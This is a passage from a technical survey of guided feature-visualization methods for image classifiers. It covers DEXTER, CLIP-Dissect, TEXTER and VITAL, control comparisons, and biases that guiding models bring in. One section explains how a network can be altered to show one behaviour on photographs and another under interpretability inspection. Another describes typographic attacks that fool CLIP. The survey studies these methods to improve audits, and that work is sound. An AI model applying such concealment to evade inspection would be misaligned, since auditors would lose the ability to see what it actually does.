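where qᵢ(y) is the probability that BERT gives to the word y in blank i. The gradient of the new term only has to pass through BERT. The software averages over all the trials of a word, so a word that it has tried many times can't take over because of one lucky image. In one run for the class "patio", the remembered word moved from "head" through "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio".

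To measure the effect, Carnemolla and colleagues drew 100 images from each finished prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The scores below are averages over 30 ImageNet classes.

| Prompt | Without pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| One blank | 23.73 | 43.93 |
| Several blanks | 11.83 | 75.43 |

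Extra blanks helped a great deal when pseudo-labels were used, but made the result worse without them, presumably because the same weak gradient was then used to find several words at once.

The pseudo-labels turn DEXTER partly into a trial-and-error search with a memory, so it is unclear how much the gradient through the generator still contributes. No experiment in the paper keeps the memory and removes this gradient, which is the computationally demanding part and the reason DEXTER needs access to the classifier's weights. When the search has a single target, all the blanks share one loss, so a word can become a pseudo-label because of what another word added to the image. It would therefore help to remove one word at a time and see whether the activation drops before reading the finished prompt as an explanation.

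### When the class name is already enough

A much simpler prompt is "a picture of a" followed by the class name. Carnemolla and colleagues compared it with DEXTER's prompts, descriptions written by ChatGPT, and captions based on DiffExplainer. They used 15 classes whose five most important units in Salient ImageNet are all labeled "core", and 15 whose top five are all labeled "spurious". The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations.

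| Prompt | Spurious-feature classes | Core-feature classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.06 ± 38.86 | 86.40 ± 23.83 |
| ChatGPT description | 41.20 ± 40.78 | 78.53 ± 34.02 |
| DiffExplainer caption | 33.20 ± 41.07 | 47.66 ± 44.80 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 ± 31.20 | 87.86 ± 15.14 |

When the classifier relies on the object itself, optimization adds almost nothing on average. The object's name alone scored 100 for eight of the 15 core-feature classes, including the lion, the cello and the jeep. With a single blank, DEXTER scored only 53.86 on these classes, so the search often misses a word that a person would have typed at once.

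The gain of 20 points on the other classes is more interesting but less certain. The large standard deviations come from differences between classes, since some prompts succeed every time and others almost never. If the two sets of 15 scores were independent, the gap would be only about one and a half times its standard error. It is more informative to compare the prompts class by class. The paper allows this for eight randomly selected classes, for which Carnemolla and colleagues repeated the test of DEXTER's prompt three times:

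| Class | Features | Class name | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniskirt | spurious | 19 | 97 |
| Ski | spurious | 56 | 79 |
| Volleyball | spurious | 66 | 55 |
| Patio | spurious | 100 | 100 |
| Library | core | 76 | 96 |
| Cowboy boot | core | 83 | 87 |
| Cello | core | 100 | 96 |
| Lion | core | 100 | 100 |

The repetitions differed by only a few points, so randomness in the image generator explains little of the result. The miniskirt class accounts for most of the improvement, and for volleyball the plain class name did better.

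A low score for the class name does not prove that the classifier relies on the surroundings. The name "magnetic compass" scored 6, although all five of its units have the label "core". Stable Diffusion may have drawn compasses unlike those in ImageNet, or something other than compasses. A high score is ambiguous too. "Dog sled" scored 98 although all its units are spurious, probably because the generator adds snow and dogs to a sled by default.

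The class name alone often lacks context. DEXTER can also write a report by having one language model caption the successful images and another summarize the captions. Carnemolla and colleagues added a few visual cues from each report to the class name. The average score over the 30 classes rose from 64.73 to 81.06, higher than with DEXTER's own prompts. "Puck" went from 0 to 79 when the prompt also mentioned ice hockey and confrontations between players. Twenty classes improved and seven stayed at 100. Of the other three, only "rifle" fell sharply, from 85 to 68, when the prompt also mentioned people in dark clothing. Some of these cues may help the generator draw the right object instead of revealing what the classifier uses, but the test does expose a cue that is wrong.

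Optimization takes about ten minutes per class on high-end graphics processors, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week. Generating 100 images without optimization takes seconds, so it makes sense to try the class names first and optimize only where they fail. Hidden units have no names to try, so searching for words is more useful for them. The comparison of prompts covers only class outputs, not hidden units.

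On Waterbirds, the benchmark in which most water birds appear in front of water, DEXTER's words are informative in themselves. Four runs for each class, each excluding words already found, produced "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. None of these words names a bird, and DEXTER's template, unlike CLIP-Illusion's prompts, doesn't mention water birds. The words are therefore better evidence that the classifier responds to backgrounds, although Stable Diffusion may well add gulls to an image of a harbour, and the classifier could be responding to them.

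Carnemolla and colleagues also used the words to correct the classifier. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the four words for each class and compared the training photographs with both averages. If a photograph of a land bird was closer to the water words, they put it in the group "land bird on water". They then trained a classifier to do well on its worst group. Its accuracy on that group was 90.5 per cent, about the same as the 89.9 per cent from the same kind of training with the true background labels. The search for words needs no photographs, but the correction uses the whole training set and its class labels.

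### Naming a unit from real photographs

CLIP can also supply words without steering any image. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, take a set of unlabelled photographs and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every photograph against every word, and the target network records how strongly each photograph excites each unit. A unit's label is the word whose CLIP scores best fit its responses:

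label = argmax_t { Σᵢ log[1 + mᵢ(p(t|xᵢ) − 1)] − log p(t) }

Here p(t|xᵢ) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word t for photograph xᵢ, and mᵢ is how much the photograph counts as an example of what the unit responds to. The value of mᵢ falls from 0.998 for the photograph with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest, which drop out of the sum. The last term subtracts how well the word fits the layer's units in general, so that a vague word that suits every photograph isn't always chosen.

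Oikarinen and Weng tested the formula on the class outputs of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct names are known. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, it found the right name for 95 per cent of the outputs. A plain cosine between CLIP's scores and the unit's activations found the right name for only 16 per cent, probably because it gives too much weight to photographs that barely excite the unit. The descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons were a good match in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took less than four minutes, compared with almost an hour for MILAN.

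CLIP-Dissect can name things that none of the photographs show. CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, contains no dogs or birds. Using only its training images, the method found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog outputs and the right species for 22 of 59 bird outputs. It identified two heron outputs from top-activating images of dolphins and dinosaurs, which would hardly have made a person think of a heron.

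CLIP-Dissect doesn't synthesize images, so no generator can add anything to the evidence. But as with top-activating images, the label may describe something that only appears beside what the unit responds to. The method also doesn't use the location of the unit's response within the photograph, which Oikarinen and Weng consider its main limitation. It also requires images of a kind that CLIP handles well, and they doubt that it would work on astronomical images without a specialized version of CLIP.

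### Drawing first and describing afterwards

TEXTER synthesizes an image but keeps language out of the search. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, designed it to explain why a classifier assigned a particular photograph to class c. It first estimates how much each unit contributed:

s_j = z_j · (1/M) Σₘ ∂F_c(m·z/M)/∂z_j, for m = 1 … M

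Here z holds the activations for the photograph, and F_c computes the score for class c from activations. The formula averages a unit's effect on the score as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values in M = 100 steps, then multiplies this average by the unit's actual activation. MACO, which changes only the phases of an image's waves, then makes one image that excites the six highest-ranking units together.

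The step into language does not use CLIP's image encoder. TEXTER takes the classifier's own features f(x) for six patches of the MACO image and converts them with a linear map:

h(f(x)) = W·f(x) + b

W and b were trained on a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs to make the result resemble CLIP's embedding of the same photograph. Details that CLIP's image encoder would detect but the classifier doesn't represent therefore can't enter the description this way. TEXTER compares the result with about 130 short phrases and returns the three that match best. A language model lists 100 of these phrases for the class, and a vision-language model generates the rest from the photograph.

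Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifier assigns the MACO images to the class it chose for the original photograph. It did so for 92 per cent of the images with a ResNet-50 but only 11 per cent with a vision transformer. When the six units came from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead, the transformer's figure rose to 99 per cent and the ResNet's fell to 83 per cent.

One example shows why the intermediate image can be useful. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, applies the same kind of map to the whole photograph. For a picture in which the classifier had detected a person, Text-To-Concept returned phrases such as "sedan shape" and "dashboard", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

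This order of steps keeps the guide's vocabulary from limiting the image. MACO's objective doesn't favor patterns that have names, so a pattern that nobody has a word for can appear as easily as any other. In DEXTER, such a pattern can appear only if some combination of words happens to produce it. The description in TEXTER is still limited by the list of phrases. Any list about people would include "hair", but if a classifier relied on a watermark that neither language model had listed, TEXTER would still return three other phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest treating uniformly low similarities as a warning that the list is inadequate. The linear map could also introduce errors, since it was fitted to photographs and MACO images look rather different.

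DEXTER has an advantage here because it generates its images from the words, so a badly chosen word tends to produce images that don't excite the unit. TEXTER and CLIP-Dissect don't test their phrases this way, but one can do so afterwards by generating images from them. Yamauchi and colleagues did something similar with Stable Diffusion. For the features of the ResNet-50, images generated from TEXTER's phrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the MACO images, compared with 0.59 for phrases drawn at random from the same list. The prompts also named the class, which may explain why the random phrases scored almost as high.

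## Telling the neuron's contribution from the guide's

DEXTER's words, CLIP-Illusion's pictures and DiG-IN's pictures all come from a search that involves a second pretrained model. This leads to an objection with three premises:

1. The optimized image depends on both the unit and the guide, so a change in either can change the picture.
2. The viewer sees only the finished image, and nothing in it marks where each part came from.
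3. Different combinations of unit and guide can produce the same content. A unit that responds to snow can lead to a snowy sled, and so can a unit that responds to sleds if the guide associates sleds with snow.

Without a further comparison, a viewer cannot tell whether part of the image comes from the neuron or the guide. Görgün and colleagues call this a key drawback of visualizations that use a generative model. The drawback applies equally when the guide is CLIP's similarity score, which changes the pixels directly.

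One reply is that unguided images don't come from the unit alone either, since they also depend on a smoothness penalty, random shifts, the scaling of the Fourier coefficients and the starting noise. Many are also unreadable, and if nobody can tell what an image shows, it hardly matters that its content came from the unit. Görgün and colleagues used a CLIP model to classify real photographs and images made from a ResNet-50 into ImageNet classes. The model was correct for 69 per cent of the photographs, 13 per cent of MACO images and 7 per cent of images from the standard Fourier recipe.

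The reply is correct about the first premise, but it leaves out a difference between the priors. A smoothness penalty can blur a boat but contains no information about boats, whereas CLIP and Stable Diffusion contain a great deal. Errors caused by a guide can therefore be mistaken for findings about the neuron, while those caused by a simple penalty are usually recognizable as errors. Guided pictures still have some value, but the objection means that they need controls.

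### A fireboat for a unit that responds to diagonals

Suppose a unit responds only to long diagonal lines, and someone visualizes it with CLIP-Illusion and the text "fireboat". The picture shows a red boat on the water with slanted jets of spray. Only the slanted lines (their number, length and sharpness) can provide evidence about the unit. The boat, the water and the colour red don't affect its activation, and it would respond equally to lines made of rope or steel. Even the slant is weak evidence, because the jets in ordinary photographs of fireboats are often slanted too.

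CLIP-Illusion also rewards the class logit, so the classifier's other units are a third source of content. The water may come from them, in which case it reflects the classifier but not this unit. *NeuroInspect* tested different weights for the logit, and the results suggest that this source matters. In these examples, at least, giving CLIP a different class name for each class was not enough to make the pictures differ, and they looked alike until the logit had enough weight.

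Measuring the content of several pictures makes the problem clearer. Let q(u, t) be the amount of some content in a picture made for unit u with text t. The invented figures below compare the diagonal unit with an unrelated control unit, using two texts:

| Unit and text | Edges that are diagonal | Area covered by spray | Area covered by a boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal unit, "fireboat" | 40% | 30% | 25% |
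| Control unit, "fireboat" | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Diagonal unit, "bookcase" | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Control unit, "bookcase" | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The diagonal unit adds 25 percentage points of diagonal edges with either text, so this content comes from the unit. The boat depends only on the text. The spray is harder to interpret, because the diagonal unit adds 10 points of it with "fireboat" and none with "bookcase". Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction:

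[q(u, t) − q(u₀, t)] − [q(u, t′) − q(u₀, t′)] = (30 − 20) − (0 − 0) = 10

Here u₀ is the control unit and t′ is the other text. The unit under study doesn't respond to spray as such, but adding spray is an easy way to get more diagonals into a picture of a fireboat. Someone who compared the two units only with the text "fireboat" would wrongly conclude that the unit under study responds to spray. The experiment therefore needs to vary both the unit and the text, with several pictures for each combination because the random start also affects the result.

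### Comparisons that separate the two

Six comparisons can help to separate the unit's contribution from the guide's. Researchers have published at least one example of each:

| Comparison | How to read it | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, another unit | Content that stays probably comes from the guide | DiG-IN (four units for water), CLIP-Illusion (several units for one class) |
| Same unit, another text | Content that stays probably comes from the unit | CLIP-Illusion (25 classes for one unit) |
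| Guide removed | A pattern that survives doesn't depend on the guide | CLIP-Illusion (without CLIP), DiG-IN (against a pixel search) |
| Guide replaced | Content that appears with only one guide depends on that guide | DiffExplainer (against an older generator) |
| Unit minimized | Content that grows when the activation rises and shrinks when it falls depends on the unit | DiG-IN |
| Text alone, no optimization | Content that is already there doesn't require the unit | DiG-IN, DEXTER |

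*NeuroInspect* lacks some of the most useful controls for CLIP-Illusion, namely pictures for randomly chosen units, for a minimized unit, for a different guide and for the text alone. It shows several units side by side for the same flower or dish, but all of them come from its ranking of likely causes of mistakes. A picture takes about 12 seconds, so ten random control units would add only about two minutes.

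Minimizing the unit's activation doesn't always work, because many units can't go below zero. If such a unit is already at zero for the starting photograph, its activation can't be lowered, and we learn nothing about the unit from an unchanged picture.

The first comparison in the table also works with a different network in place of a different unit. Augustin and colleagues build it into the objective when they look for images on which two classifiers f and g disagree about a class y:

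max over x of p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

The search uses the same generator for both classifiers, and content that raises both probabilities equally does not improve its score. Augustin and colleagues compared a vision transformer trained to resist adversarial examples with an ordinary one. As the text-only control, they used pictures generated with only the class name, which both classifiers mostly recognized. Starting from these pictures, the search kept the shapes of the objects but gave them smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and the ordinary classifier's confidence fell to zero. The change in texture must therefore come from the optimization. The result fits earlier evidence that robust classifiers rely more on shape.

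Two other classifiers labeled empty wine glasses differently, one as "goblet" and the other as "red wine". The same subtraction could distinguish two units of one network.

*DEXTER* compares two classifiers whose training data differed in a known way. Both distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, but one training set was balanced by gender, while the other had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group. DEXTER generated 50 images per class, and a language model summarized their captions in a report. For the classifier with the unbalanced training set, the reports mentioned a slight excess of men in the younger group and a predominance of women in the older one. For the balanced classifier, they mentioned no notable gender bias. The guiding models were the same in both cases, so this difference probably comes from the classifiers. But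 the reports also differed on skin tone, which the researchers had not deliberately changed, so the cause of that difference is unknown.

Agreement between classifiers is harder to interpret. *DEXTER* also compares four ImageNet classifiers and judges the class "jeep" biased in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in a version trained to resist adversarial examples. It judges the class for baseball players biased in all four and suggests that ImageNet is the cause. That may be right, but the shared result could also come from the image generator and language models, which were the same in all four analyses.

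When the guide is the generator itself, removing it means searching over pixels, which usually makes the picture much harder to read. *Readout Representation* (2025) runs both this test and its opposite in a related task, reconstructing images from a network's internal activations. It uses a deep image prior, an untrained generator whose architecture favours natural-looking images. One experiment optimizes pixels without the generator. The other leaves out the network under study and applies the generator to perturbed pixels, so any clean-up must come from the prior. The equivalent of the second experiment for a guided feature visualization would be to run the guide without the neuron.

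Changing the guide can completely change the apparent explanation. For CaffeNet's "bee" output, DiffExplainer produced flowers, while an older generator had produced bees. Comparing two guides can show that at least one of them affects the content, but not which picture represents the neuron more accurately.

*GRAIL* (2026), which explains networks that classify time series such as heart recordings, measured the effect of such a swap. As it moved from a simple analytic generator to more heavily learned ones, its faithfulness score for realistic inputs fell from 0.662 to 0.610 and then to 0.430, while the score for unrealistic inputs rose. The ranking of the generators so depended on which kind of input was scored. *GRAIL* recommends testing directly how well a generator fits the data, because its faithfulness scores were insensitive to errors in the generator's own estimates of uncertainty.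 For images, it would be sensible to check that the generator can produce the relevant kind of photograph before using it to explain a unit.

### Starting DEXTER with the wrong word

DEXTER's developers also tested whether the search would go wrong if it started with a misleading pseudo-label (the provisional answer for a blank in the prompt). For the class "tiger", for example, they started with "lion". Using the same 30 classes as in their comparison of prompts, they again counted how many of 100 images the classifier assigned to the intended class.

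| Start | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading word | 65.3 | 88.4 | 76.8 |
| Ordinary | 63.0 | 87.6 | 75.4 |

The scores were slightly higher with the misleading words, though the difference is probably noise. The search can evidently recover from a bad start, but *DEXTER* doesn't report the loss initially assigned to the planted word, so it's unclear how demanding the test was. An ordinary blank starts with an infinite loss, so the first word tried always becomes the new answer. If the planted word also started with an infinite loss, the search would have discarded it almost immediately.

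The researchers interpret the result as evidence that the output reflects the classifier and not the biases of BERT or Stable Diffusion. But both conditions used the same two models. If Stable Diffusion always draws tigers in tall grass, it does so whether the search begins with "lion" or with a random word. The guide's own associations affect every step, so recovering from a planted word doesn't show that the output is free of them.

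The score also counts classifications and ignores what else is in the images. A tiger in tall grass and a tiger on a plain background both count as successes, even if the unit responds only to the stripes. The words can also differ with the starting point. The provisional answers for "patio" included "restaurant", "school", "pool" and "residence" after a misleading start, but none of these appeared after an ordinary one. A better test of the guide's influence would replace BERT or Stable Diffusion with another model and check which words and objects remain.

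### When a network treats synthetic images differently

All these comparisons assume that a unit responds to synthetic images for the same reasons as it responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show that this need not be true. They built a small circuit into GoogLeNet that gives a unit one behaviour for photographs and another for feature visualizations. In simplified form, the new unit A computes

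A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

F and D are the activations of a unit for feathers and a unit for doughnuts, and k is a large constant. E comes from a detector that returns 1 for photographs and 0 for images that arise during feature visualization. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F, so the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualization, the second term is zero and A equals D, so the picture shows a doughnut.

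The detector was right for 99.49 per cent of the test images. When Geirhos and colleagues applied this trick to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa by replacing the doughnut unit with a fixed pattern.

Visualizations can also be manipulated without a detector. Because standard visualizations excite units far more strongly than photographs do, Geirhos and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 extra units that stay inactive for photographs and respond only to much stronger input. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

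Geirhos and colleagues tested these tricks only on the standard recipe, but both could probably work against guided methods. A detector should recognize CLIP-Illusion's images easily because that method also starts from noise, but DiG-IN starts from a realistic image, so the manipulator would need a detector for Stable Diffusion's output. The silent units would work only if the guided image excites the unit much more than photographs do. CLIP-Illusion's images excited units 43 per cent more on average, which may or may not be enough. These tricks matter mainly when someone audits a network that another party trained and could have altered.

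Networks that nobody has manipulated can also process synthetic images differently. Geirhos and colleagues made visualizations of GoogLeNet's class outputs and compared the activations they caused in each layer with those caused by photographs. Their measure amounts to

similarity = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

where each ρ is an average rank correlation between two sets of activations. For ρ_vis, the pair is a visualization and a photograph of the same class; for ρ_same, two photographs of the same class; and for ρ_diff, two photographs of different classes. The result is 1 if the network processes the visualization like another photograph of the class, and 0 if it has no more in common with such photographs than an unrelated image does.

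The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations from a visualization of "cat" were no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than those from a photograph of a pizza were. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

This finding may not hold for guided images, which look more like photographs and would probably score higher. But a high score would prove less, because Stable Diffusion can draw a cat from the prompt "a photograph of a cat", and the classifier would probably process it much like a real photograph even though no unit had influenced the picture. The check can detect unnatural images but not natural-looking content that the guide has added. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the check as necessary but not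 sufficient.

A picture can also look natural to people and still affect a network differently. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), mild blurring lowered the activation of 22 of 64 neurons, and medium blurring lowered the activation of 37. A generator that smooths fine texture could have a similar effect.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a viewer can predict a unit's activation on other images from its most and least exciting images and their activations. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the difference between them, and no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any rule, there is another possible unit with the same two images and activations for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some image.

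For example, one unit might respond to all cats and another only to near copies of one cat picture. If both have that picture as their maximum, the viewer can't tell them apart. The theorem holds for neural networks in general, and also for functions that always rise or always fall with each input. Prediction is reliable for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single variable, but no image classifier is that simple.

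This result also applies to guided images, because it doesn't depend on how the search found the maximum. A guided image is usually not the unit's true maximum, so on its own it guarantees no more than the maximum would. But the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that typical units are unpredictable. It also assumes the viewer has only two images, so measuring a unit's response to many images, including those made for other units, provides information the theorem leaves out. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods.

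### Matching real photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that more reliable methods might have to abandon activation maximization. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, instead makes an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

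Each channel produces a grid of activations. VITAL sorts these values from lowest to highest, both for the synthetic image and for each reference. It averages the references rank by rank and minimizes the squared difference:

L = Σ over channels of (1/P) Σᵢ (z₍ᵢ₎ − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here P is the number of values in the grid, z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest value for the synthetic image, and r₍ᵢ₎ is the average of the i-th lowest values for the references. The full loss sums this term over several layers and adds small penalties for noise. An image filled with dog heads would have too many high values in a channel that detects dog heads, which would raise the loss, whereas activation maximization would reward the repetition. But sorting discards the positions of the activations. Görgün and colleagues report lost local detail and unrealistic structure in some pictures, including one of a Persian cat.

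For hidden units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's response among the earlier activations that contributed to it. For example, a unit that responds to birds' beaks may have many reference patches with grass in the background, and the grass activates other channels. These channels contribute little to the unit's response, so their relevance is low and the synthetic image doesn't have to reproduce the grass.

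No second network influences the pixels in VITAL, but the reference photographs now serve as a guide. This is most obvious for class outputs, where the main version leaves out the relevance weights, so the class output doesn't appear in the loss. As with the inversion of CLIP, two classifiers that recognize ostriches by different features would therefore get the same picture if their hidden layers, the photographs and the random start were identical.

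Görgün and colleagues tried relevance weights for class outputs. In their picture for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the stem disappeared, leaving only the cap and the colour of its spores. They describe this as a tradeoff between human interpretability and faithfulness. The picture without the stem is more informative for someone who wants to know what the classifier uses.

They also tested the dependence on photographs directly by adding images from other classes to the references:

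| Wrong-class images added | CLIP recognizes the class | ResNet-50 recognizes the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 56.2% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 47.3% | 99.9% |

CLIP, which was not used to make these images, recognized fewer and fewer of them. The ResNet-50 under study still assigned almost all of them to the intended class, so its output did not show that the content had changed. When the researchers chose the references at random, without regard to class or activation, the images became incoherent.

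VITAL makes the guide's contribution much easier to inspect, though it still has to be told apart from the neuron's. A person can look through 50 photographs and notice that most contain snow, but nobody can look through the 400 million image-text pairs CLIP was trained on. One can also easily replace the photographs with ones that contain no snow and run the method again.

### Changing a feature and decoding the result

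Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, reverse the usual procedure. Instead of looking for an image that excites a unit, they change the unit's activation and turn the altered representation into an image. Their units are features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, in two vision transformers called DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. To change feature k in the vector h that represents one patch of a photograph, Gu and colleagues compute

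h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z_k · w_k

where z_k is the feature's activation in that patch and w_k is its direction. With γ = 1 nothing changes, γ = 0 removes the feature, and higher values strengthen it. They edit only the patches that account for 80 per cent of the feature's total activation. A separately trained decoder then converts the patch vectors back into an image.

They compare the edited image with the decoder's reconstruction of the unedited vectors, not with the original photograph, so flaws that the decoder adds to every image appear in both versions. In one example, the top-activating photographs showed birds with pale tails, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white, which supports the colour interpretation.

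Gu and colleagues also checked whether the pictures contained the intended change by feeding the edited images back into the transformer and measuring the feature again. They did this for features of single patches and for features of the [CLS] token, a vector that summarizes the whole image. The decoder can't use the [CLS] token directly, so they changed its features by changing the patch features that influence them most.

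| Feature type | Response moved in the intended direction | Response rose consistently with strength | Correlation between strength and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patches | 64.4% | 63.1% | 0.71 |
| [CLS] token | 87.0% | 73.9% | 0.93 |

If the edits had no systematic effect, about half of the responses would move in the intended direction. The result for the [CLS] token is good evidence that the edits usually affect the intended feature. For single patches, more than a third of the edits didn't move the response in the intended direction. Either the decoder didn't render the change or the transformer didn't detect it, so a single edited picture can be misleading.

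Adding the edited images to example photographs only slightly improved predictions of what would excite a feature. Gu and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.6-Terra to predict which of two new photographs would excite a feature more. In a collection of bird photographs, it was right for 73.0 per cent of the pairs when given example photographs that excited the feature strongly and weakly, and for 74.8 per cent when also given the edited images. Accuracy improved in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and transformer, but for DINOv3 on ImageNet it fell from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent.

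This tests causation more directly than comparing finished visualizations, because the researchers change one feature and leave the rest of the representation alone. But the decoder is also a learned prior. If white tails and bright light often occurred together in its training images, it might brighten the whole scene when only the tail feature was edited. Subtracting the unedited reconstruction wouldn't remove this error, since it appears only when the feature changes. Repeating the edit with an independently trained decoder could reveal the error, unless both decoders had learned the same association.

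## Errors and social biases the guiding model brings in

Control comparisons can show that the guiding model added something to a picture, but preventing such errors also requires knowing their causes. The documented cases have different causes, so a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

### Ambiguous names and broken compounds

ImageNet labels many of its classes with a list of synonyms, such as "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump", where "trump" is an old name for the instrument. CLIP learned from internet text, where "Trump" nearly always means the politician. According to *NeuroInspect*, pictures that CLIP-Illusion makes with this label as the prompt may include Donald Trump's face beside an instrument. ImageNet has no class for politicians, so the face almost certainly comes from CLIP.

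The face is an obvious mistake, but other ambiguities are harder to notice. If the prompt "crane", meant for the machine, added a long feathered neck to an image of a building site, a viewer might well conclude that the unit responds to long thin shapes in general.

Names made of several words cause a related problem. Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to search for images on which two ImageNet classifiers disagree. One was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. The other was a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which needs no such training because it simply picks the class name closest to the image in the joint embedding. The search found images that CLIP confidently assigned to the wrong class:

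- For "waffle iron", a waffle with no iron.
- For "steel arch bridge", an arch bridge made of stone.
- For "wooden spoon", a spoon lying on a wooden table.
- For "space bar", the words "space bar" in front of a background of outer space.

Optimized images can be atypical, so Augustin and colleagues also looked for real ones in LAION-5B, a public collection of several billion images with texts. They searched for "an image of a bar in space", for example, and CLIP made the same mistakes on the images they found. It also classified 7 of ImageNet's 50 validation images of viaducts (14 per cent) as steel arch bridges.

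A simplified model of the text encoder shows how such errors can arise. Suppose the embedding of "space bar" is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings of its words:

v ≈ α·v_space + β·v_bar, so that u·v ≈ α·u·v_space + β·u·v_bar

An image of a bar among the stars scores well on both terms, while a photograph of a keyboard may score poorly on both, even though only the photograph shows a space bar. The same model fits CLIP's poor handling of word order, which turned a big dog chasing a small kitten into the reverse.

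Adding a wooden table to a guided visualization can raise the guide's score for "wooden spoon", and the viewer may then think the unit responds to tables. Stable Diffusion also receives its prompts through a CLIP text encoder and seems to have trouble with some of the same names. In *DEXTER*, the classifier labeled only 6 of 100 images generated from "a picture of a space bar" as space bars. The number rose to 57 when the prompt also mentioned "grid layouts with framed artworks and black-and-white imagery". Perhaps the generator then drew rows of pale rectangles that resemble keys. If so, framed artworks would be a misleading explanation of what the classifier responds to.

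Augustin and colleagues then asked how the misclassified viaducts would have to change for CLIP to recognize them. The edits mainly changed the shape of the arch, and in one example they raised CLIP's confidence in "viaduct" from 0.00 to 0.99. They conclude that CLIP separates the two classes by the shape of the arch instead of the material. That is plausible, but the edits came from Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder is also a CLIP model. If both models associate "viaduct" with a certain kind of arch, the generator will tend to draw that arch even if a smaller change would have been enough.

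### Written words and unfamiliar images

CLIP often mistakes a written word in an image for the thing it names. When Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They call such cases typographic attacks. One unit in CLIP responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and the technology news site The Decoder described how drawing dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle was enough for CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank. Adding candidate texts that mention the label reportedly makes the error less common, which suggests that CLIP's image encoder registers both the apple and the label.

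A search guided by CLIP can exploit CLIP's sensitivity to written words by writing the class name into the picture. If the target network is an ordinary classifier, stray letters are therefore more likely to come from CLIP than from the unit. This slightly weakens one of the best findings made with CLIP-Illusion, that a unit seemed to respond to watermarks on photographs of sweet peas. The watermarks in the training photographs still support that interpretation, but it would be stronger if the marks in the generated picture didn't spell out the flower's name and remained when the prompt named a different flower.

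Some images are unlike those CLIP was trained on. *NeuroInspect* applied CLIP-Illusion to a ResNet-18 trained to sort Lego bricks, and the pictures activated the units but remained unreadable. Internet captions probably seldom distinguish one type of brick from another. If so, CLIP's embeddings of the class names are nearly the same, and guiding with any of them produces much the same picture. The constant ε, which weakens CLIP's influence in such cases, did not solve the problem. This failure is at least obvious, so it is less likely to mislead anyone than a clear picture of the wrong thing.

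### Gender and sexual content in CLIP

Social biases are harder to recognize as errors, because a picture of a male mechanic looks normal. Kazemi and colleagues measured them by inverting CLIP 100 times for each of several prompts, starting each time from different random noise. A second CLIP model then classified each image as showing a man or a woman.

| Prompt describes | Images classified as women |
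|---|---|
| A nurse, a kindergarten teacher or a midwife | 100 for each |
| A firefighter or a construction worker | 1 for each |
| A mechanic | 3 |
| A successful university student | 2 |
| A person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| A person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| A thief or other criminal | 4 |

These prompts show that CLIP defaults to a man unless the occupation is stereotypically female. They don't show that it associates men with success, because high and low pay gave almost the same result. When the prompt specified a gender, at least 98 of the 100 images matched it. The classifying model can therefore recognize gender in clear cases, but it might share the first model's bias in unclear ones, such as a figure in a helmet.

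These numbers probably exaggerate how strongly CLIP associates the occupations with gender. If the best picture of a male mechanic reaches a similarity of 0.31 and the best picture of a female one reaches 0.30, nearly every search could end with a man, because optimization maximizes the score instead of sampling men and women in proportion to their scores. In feature visualization, a slight bias in the guiding model can likewise determine the gender of every person a viewer sees.

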